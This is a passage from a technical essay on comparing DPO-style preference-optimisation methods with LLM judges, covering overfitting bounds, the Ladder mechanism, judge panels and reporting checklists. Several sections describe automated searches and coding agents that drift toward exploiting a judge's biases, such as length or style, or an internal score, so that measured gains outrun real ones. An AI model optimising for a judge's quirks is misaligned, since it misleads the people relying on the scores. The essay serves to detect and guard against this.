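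DPO shows the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the SFT checkpoint, the win rate rose and then fell. Most runs with a low $\beta$ did best within the first quarter of an epoch. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest hardly did with IPO. Adding a length penalty did not remove the decline, so length can't have been the only cause.

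That experiment measured quality by a judge's win rate, which makes it weaker evidence about human opinion. But the GPT-4 win rate fell when a model overfitted to the preference pairs, so a team that chose $\beta$ by that win rate would have avoided the over-optimised settings. Selecting by a judge in the outer loop can therefore correct overfitting in the inner loop, as long as the judge doesn't share the faults of the preference labels.

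### Why automation could amplify judge bias

In the usual setup, the labels and the judge both come from the GPT-4 family. If a setting makes the model overfit to GPT-4's preferences, the judge's score may keep rising when it should fall. The outer loop would then favour the settings that overfit most, and neither loop would include a measurement that could detect this.

A larger benchmark doesn't reduce overfitting to the judge's bias. If the normal example also includes sampling noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lead of the best of 100 candidates consists of 1.4 points each of quality, bias and noise. With enough prompts to eliminate the noise, the winner has 1.8 points each of quality and bias. The winner is then a better model, and its score is more accurate overall because the noise is gone. But bias inflates the score by more than before, because a more precise score makes it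 easier to select for the judge's bias.

Automated search is also adaptive, whereas the calculations so far assume that all candidates come from one fixed distribution. If a loss that lengthens answers scores well, GPT-4 or an evolution strategy will propose more losses like it, which shifts the whole distribution towards losses that lengthen answers. Adaptive search increases whichever is easier to increase, quality or bias. That may well be quality at first, but once the obvious improvements have been made, increasing the bias may become the easier way to raise the score.

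Adaptivity also makes ordinary overfitting to the prompts worse. According to Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, adaptively testing $k$ classifiers on $n$ yes-or-no items can, in the worst case, inflate a score by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. For candidates fixed in advance, the inflation grows only with $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$. With 100 candidates and 805 prompts, the adaptive worst case is roughly five times as large, ignoring constants. Overfitting can also happen without a deliberate attack. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes it in an ordinary procedure, in which an analyst uses the same held-out data to choose variables and then to test the resulting classifier.

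A person who compares six methods by hand will probably read some of the answers. A program that tests 100 losses overnight uses only the scores unless someone adds another check, so an obvious fault such as padding can persist for many rounds.

### How little a loss can learn about the test prompts

The worst case for adaptive testing requires control over the prediction for each test item. A search over losses gives nothing like that control, because it changes only a line or two of training code and the model trains on data other than the test items. The effect on any one of the 805 answers is practically impossible to predict.

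Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, offer a way to quantify this argument. Let $T$ be the loss that the search finally chooses, $\phi_T$ its measured win rate, and $\mu_T$ the win rate it would have on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T]\,\big| \le \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2\,I}{n}}.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise in the scores, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $\sigma$ is at most one half when each verdict lies between 0 and 1. If the choice doesn't depend on the noise, $I$ and the expected inflation are both zero. If the search can end at any of $M$ losses, $I$ is at most $\ln M$. On AlpacaEval, this limits the expected inflation to 5.3 points for 100 possible losses and 9.3 points for a million.

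Both figures are upper bounds, and the true inflation should be well below them. Candidates share much of the noise in their scores, and a language model that proposes losses relies heavily on published work, which is unrelated to the noise in this benchmark. With ten times as many prompts, the upper bound for a million losses drops to 2.9 points.

But the bound covers only errors that would change with a new set of prompts. A judge's preference for long answers is already part of $\mu_T$, so it remains even when an unlimited supply of prompts brings the bound down to zero. Exploiting a general preference also takes far less information than fitting 805 particular prompts, because a few scores are enough to show that longer answers score higher.

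### Why heavily reused benchmarks held up

Reusing test sets has done little damage in practice, despite long-standing worries about it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the best predictive model. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the winner. A competitor who has overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private one.

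Very few competitions in the analysis showed much overfitting. The most popular one scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores agreed closely even among the top 10%. In another of the four largest, the top entries' public scores were about one percentage point too high. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had noticeably larger gaps, and all five had either very small test sets or public and private test sets that were not split at random from the same data.

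*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a later analysis of automated tuning, is also fairly encouraging. It found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of the searches it examined, and at least some in the other 40%.

There are two reasons not to apply the Kaggle result directly to judge benchmarks. The first is that all three benchmarks are far smaller than the minimum of 10,000 test examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest as protection against overfitting. MT-Bench has 80 questions, fewer than the 90 public examples in one of the five outlying competitions.

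More importantly, Kaggle scores the public and private parts of the test set in the same way. If the people who labelled a set of animal photographs had marked every wolf in the snow as a dog, a model that learned this mistake would gain on both parts, and comparing them would show no overfitting. Similarly, if a judge favours headings, a loss that makes a model write more of them will do well on both old and new prompts scored by that judge. The Kaggle study therefore shows that selection rarely exploits sampling noise much, but it can't detect selection for a fault in the measure itself.

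### A search whose internal score stopped being useful

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly an automated search can make two measures that had agreed diverge. In it, an Amazon system of the same name trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, seven copies of a coding agent changed the training recipe or the data, and an eighth reran the baseline to measure noise. The system scored candidates on an internal set of puzzles and submitted models to the competition's leaderboard.

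| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In the third, the agents raised accuracy on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. This pushed the overall internal score to between 0.93 and 0.94, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The agent that planned each round then revised its instructions to ask for changes that might lower the internal score while helping on the leaderboard. The final model scored 0.86, one point behind the best human entry.

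This was overfitting in the sense that the gap between the internal and leaderboard scores grew from zero to eight points in one round, although the leaderboard score did not fall. Luck is an unlikely explanation. The best of 24 equally good candidates would be overrated by eight points only if the internal score had a standard error of about four points, and the close agreement between the scores in earlier rounds suggests much less noise. The result resembles extremal Goodhart, since the internal score predicted the leaderboard score well up to about 0.84 but poorly above that.

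The result doesn't show what would happen with a chat judge. The puzzles have correct answers, so the gap can't come from a judge's preferences and probably reflects a difference between the internal puzzles and those on the leaderboard. Shi and colleagues also ran the search only once. Because the search used leaderboard results to guide each new round, the final 0.86 is not an independent test score.

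The recovery in the fourth round depended on that second measurement. Without the leaderboard, the third round would have looked like the search's greatest success, as it would to a program given only one judge's win rate.

### The experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would run a judge-guided search over perhaps 1,000 losses, save the leading loss after trying 10, 100 and 1,000, and retrain with each saved loss using new seeds. It would then use the same judge on new prompts, an unrelated judge, and human votes to compare the resulting models with a well-tuned DPO model. A lead that disappears on new prompts was luck, while one that survives with the original judge but not with human voters was judge bias. If people like the later leaders better than the earlier ones, a larger search is still worthwhile despite its inflated scores. If they like them less, automation has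 made the models themselves worse, which is more serious than inflating their scores. A second search of the same size that hides the scores from the program would show how much of the effect comes from adapting to them.

None of the searches in the previous section compared successive leaders by human votes. DiscoPOP came closest, but versions of GPT-4 judged both its search and the language tests that followed. It is unclear whether another group has made this comparison for a chat judge, and the computing time required may have discouraged it. If losses had a spread of 1.5 points in true quality and 2 in judge bias, the leaders after 10 and 1,000 losses would differ by only 1.5 points in true quality. A single leader's quality would vary almost as much from one search to the next, so a reliable answer would take ten or more complete searches. At DiscoPOP's half hour per loss, ten searches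 of 1,000 losses each would take about seven months on eight A100 processors.

At the prices Lushtaku and colleagues report, part of the test would cost about $40: having an unrelated open judge score the stored AlpacaEval answers of 100 candidates. If the leaders' advantage keeps growing under the original judge but stops growing under the new one, the search has probably begun to fit the original judge's preferences. If the advantage grows under both, the improvement may be real or the two judges may share a bias, and only human votes can distinguish between those explanations.

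## A procedure for choosing and reporting a method

Several checks are cheap, including asking a second judge to score stored answers, and they work best if a team plans them before training. The costs below are for 20 candidates with eight billion parameters each. They are based on the assumption that a training run takes two hours on four H200 processors, the upper limit that Qu and colleagues report, and that a thousand verdicts cost 25 cents, as Lushtaku and colleagues found for Gemma-4-31B.

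1. Write down what a better answer is, and for whom. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, advise doing this before choosing a judge, so that the judge's abilities don't determine what the team measures. The team should also set the smallest improvement that would justify changing methods. This takes an afternoon.
2. Fix the SFT checkpoint, preference pairs, chat template and decoding settings, and give every method the same number of runs. Otherwise the comparison partly measures tuning. Twenty runs take 40 hours on four processors.
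3. Split the prompts at random into a search set, a validation set and a final set. This costs only the effort of collecting enough prompts.
4. Use one judge for the search and add a judge from another family for the final test. With 800 search prompts and both answer orders, the search needs 32,000 verdicts, or about $8. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they don't count as two families.
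5. Record the raw win rate, the LC win rate and the mean answer length for every candidate. A lead in only one of the two win rates depends on the length correction. This is free.
6. Train each finalist again with three new seeds. The run that won the search shouldn't count, because the team chose it partly for its luck. Two finalists need six runs, or 12 hours on four processors.
7. Run tests with known answers on the finalists and have people compare their answers without knowing which model wrote which. The tests cost computing time. If a comparison takes three minutes, 400 of them take 20 hours.
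8. Publish the number of candidates tried and the results from all three sets of prompts. This takes a page in the appendix.

A team can narrow the settings in step 2 without a judge. Najafi and Fyshe used accuracy on held-out preference pairs. This measure consistently favoured the smallest $\beta$ they tried, 0.01, as the AlpacaEval sweep by Qu and colleagues did for DPO. But like any check on the preference data, it can fail to show that a model's own answers have grown long.

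### Three sets of prompts

The team uses the search set mainly to eliminate poor settings, so this set can be small. The validation set is for choosing among the few that remain and deciding when to stop. If the search score keeps rising while the validation score stays level, further searching is probably fitting noise in the search prompts. Whenever the team changes something in response to a validation score, the validation set becomes part of the search too.

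The final set has to be the largest because reliably detecting a two-point difference takes about 3,500 prompts. The team uses this set only once, so if the result is disappointing and the team goes back to tuning, the team needs a new final set.

All three sets should come from one pool, with near-duplicates removed before the split. If the final prompts come from a different source, a smaller lead may only mean that the method suits those prompts less well. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are useful additional tests because they allow comparison with published results. But they aren't fresh, even for a team that has never run them, because researchers used these benchmarks to choose the recommended settings for many variants.

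### The Ladder mechanism

An automated search can query the search set hundreds of times. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to limit what it learns from the answers. They designed it for machine-learning competitions and measured error, but the rule is easy to restate for win rates. If $S_t$ is the measured win rate of candidate $t$ and $\eta$ a fixed margin, the program receives

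$$R_t = \begin{cases} [S_t]_\eta & \text{if } S_t > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $[S_t]_\eta$ is the score rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best released score is 40. A candidate that scores 42.6 gets back 42. A candidate that scores 41.5 gets back 40, and so does one that scores 31.

With this margin, the released score can rise on at most 50 occasions, however many candidates the program tries, so the feedback carries little information about the particular prompts. Blum and Hardt prove that, for $k$ candidates, $n$ prompts and a suitable margin, the released score stays within a constant times $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the best candidate's true score. This bound grows far more slowly with $k$ than the adaptive worst case of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

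For 20 candidates and 800 prompts, the Ladder's bound is about 23 points even before its constant factor is applied, so the guarantee is of no practical use at this size. The Ladder did better in experiments, which used a version that sets its own margin and releases a score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. In one experiment, an attacker submitted random guesses at 4,000 yes-or-no labels and combined the luckiest by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard showed a large improvement that didn't exist. The Ladder overrated the result by no more than one would expect for the best of the same number of random submissions. Blum and Hardt also recalculated the rankings of a real competition with the Ladder, using its 1,785 submissions, and only a few places in the top ten changed.

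A candidate no better than the current best appears to beat it by more than one standard error about 15% of the time, so the winner still needs a test on fresh prompts. The Ladder also assesses a trained model, not the method behind it, so it can't detect a lucky training seed. It doesn't protect against judge bias either, because it uses the judge's verdicts as ground truth.

Parallel searches also weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. A team that runs five searches on the same prompts should therefore put them all through one Ladder. The drawback is that the team can then no longer tell a near miss from a complete failure in each search.

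### What a panel of judges adds

A team can have several judges score the same answers and average their verdicts. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of small models from different families did better than one large judge across six datasets. The panel also showed less bias towards its members' own families and cost less than a seventh as much. Feuer and colleagues noted in the same year that papers rarely varied or combined judges, probably because of the cost, which is no longer much of an obstacle at current prices.

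Averaging removes errors that the judges make independently. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. As $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so even a very large panel with this correlation would be worth only 2.6 judges.

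Those items had fixed labels such as "contradiction", but the result is similar for preference pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open judges on UltraFeedback and found them equivalent to 3.36 independent judges. Model family made some difference, but using several families didn't remove the shared errors. A panel from a single family can add almost nothing beyond one judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of Qwen3 judges. At those correlations, five judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones.

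A team should average the judges' votes on each prompt before calculating the standard error across prompts, because counting every vote as separate evidence makes a result look too certain. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges each compared 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent put the result 2.03 standard errors from zero, enough to pass the usual 5% test, but treating each pair as one observation put it at 1.52, which is not enough.

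Averaging similarly reduces judges' individual biases but not the biases they share. Suppose a shared bias towards a variant's style raises every judge's score for it by 1.5 points, and each judge's individual biases add or subtract about another 1.5. If four judges' individual biases are independent, averaging halves that part to about 0.75 points, but the shared 1.5 points remain. A panel therefore helps against one judge's bias towards its own model family, but not against a shared bias towards style, which all four of Feuer and colleagues' judges seemed to have.

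For the final test, it is better to report each judge's results separately. An average lead of one point can mean that two judges both found a one-point lead, or that one found a three-point lead and the other a one-point deficit. Only the second case is a warning of bias. Each judge should also see the answers in both orders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges it tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

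### Human labels for the finalists

If all the judges share a bias, only people or tests with known answers can reveal it. With 400 blind comparisons by people, the share of wins has a margin of error of five percentage points, which is enough to detect a method that judges rate much higher than people do, but not to confirm a small lead. If two models win 43% and 40% of comparisons against the same baseline, the better one should win about 53% of comparisons against the other, and detecting that reliably takes about 2,000 comparisons.

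Human labels can also correct the judge's scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for judges that mark answers right or wrong:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers the judge accepts. People label a sample of answers as right or wrong, and the team uses these labels to estimate $\hat q_1$, the share of right answers the judge accepts, and $\hat q_0$, the share of wrong answers it rejects. The same formula works for win rates, with human preferences in place of right and wrong. If the judge does little better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero and the correction magnifies any error in the estimates.

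Reusing the two rates from one model's labelled answers for another model can give badly wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions, on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw verdicts from Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared rates put it 33.0 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so no single pair of rates suited both.

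Gemma and Qwen were almost exactly tied on mathematics questions, yet the raw verdicts of two judges gave Qwen significant leads of 4.6 and 3.8 points. Candidates trained from the same SFT checkpoint are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so a judge's error rates probably differ less between them. But the candidates are usually nearly tied, so even a small difference in error rates can decide the winner. A team that wants to correct its scores should therefore label answers from each finalist.

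### A worked case

A hypothetical team compares DPO with three variants and tries five settings of each, which makes 20 candidates. On 800 search prompts, the best variant has an LC win rate of 43.0 and the best DPO model 40.0. Their answers are about the same length, and the same two remain on top on the validation set. The team trains each with three new seeds and has two judges score the same answers to 3,200 final prompts.

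| Test | What changed | Variant's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search set, first judge | – | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Final set, first judge | Prompts and seeds | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Final set, second judge | Judge only | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The standard errors assume that the choice of prompts adds 1.5 points of error to a gap measured on 800 prompts and 0.75 points to one measured on 3,200, and that changing the seed typically moves a score by one point.

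The first drop, of 1.8 points, is probably noise. The judge stayed the same and the prompts came from the same pool, so a steady preference for the variant's style would have persisted. Selection explains part of the drop. The variants had 15 candidates between them and DPO had five, so even if all 20 were equally good, the best variant would lead by about 0.8 points on average. The rest is well within the drop's standard error of 2.3 points.

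The second drop, of 0.9 points, can't come from new prompts or seeds because both judges scored the same answers. It reflects either a systematic difference in how the judges score or random variation in their verdicts. The team can compare these explanations by calculating the difference between the two judges' scores for the lead on each prompt. If the mean difference has a standard error of 0.7 points, the drop is 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence of bias. It also doesn't show which judge is biased, since the second may be biased against the variant. The quickest way to form a view is to read the answers on which the judges disagree most.

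The other checks don't support choosing the variant over DPO. Its scores on tests with known answers match DPO's, and people prefer its answers in 206 of 400 comparisons, or 51.5%.

Before starting, the team decided that an improvement of less than two points wouldn't justify a new method. The lead under the second judge is 0.3 points, give or take 2.2, so the team keeps plain DPO. A variant usually adds settings that need retuning for every new base model, and LSC-DPO adds three. If the team needed only one model and had already trained both, it could reasonably use the one with the higher estimate, but it shouldn't claim to have found a better method.

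If the lead had been 2.8 points under the first judge on the final set and 0.3 under the second, the drop of 2.5 points would have been more than three standard errors, and judge bias would have been the obvious explanation. If the lead had instead been 2.8 under the first judge and 2.6 under the second, that would have been a good reason to adopt the variant, as long as the human comparison didn't contradict it.

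Before adopting a complicated variant, a team should also try a simple imitation of it. Qu and colleagues did this for LSC-DPO by training with three schedules that changed $\beta$ between the same starting and final values but ignored the state of training. On Llama3-8B, these schedules gave LC win rates of 19.1 to 20.3, compared with 19.2 for DPO and 22.7 for LSC-DPO. If one of the schedules had reached 22, it would have been the better choice because it is simpler.

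### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The lead appears only in the raw win rate | Longer answers | Compare mean lengths and the LC win rate |
| Answers get longer as the search goes on | The search is selecting for the judge's length bias | Read the answers and limit their length |
| The lead disappears on fresh prompts with the same judge | Luck in the search | Use more prompts and new seeds |
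| The lead disappears with a new judge | The first judge's tastes, or a less accurate second judge | Ask people about the answers on which the judges disagree |
| The judge's score rises but ground-truth scores stay flat | A change of style, or an improvement the tests don't measure | Run a blind human comparison |

### What to publish

Chehbouni and colleagues recently listed 45 questions, and answering them takes much more detail than most method papers give. Several cover the judge's version, date of access, full prompt, sampling settings and cost, and how verdicts become a score. Others cover every judge and prompt the team tried, the results of that tuning and why it stopped. Reporting the tuning matters because a team that tries five judging prompts and keeps the one under which its own method wins has run a second search, over prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues based their recommendations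 on a literature review and didn't test whether following them makes evaluations more accurate.

Fiedler's seven-item checklist is more statistical. It calls for researchers to state which sources of randomness a confidence interval covers, report the judge's error rates for each model, and weaken their claims when those rates are poor or unstable. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends stating whether a language model evaluated the answers, annotated data, or did both. In comparisons of preference-optimisation methods, a language model often does both, which creates the risk of preference leakage.

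The invented team could report its main result as follows: "We trained 20 candidates, five for each of four methods. The best variant led DPO by 3.0 points on the search prompts, by 1.2 ± 2.2 on new prompts, and by 0.3 ± 2.2 on the same new prompts with a second judge." It should also release the finalists' answers so others can rescore them after either judge is retired.
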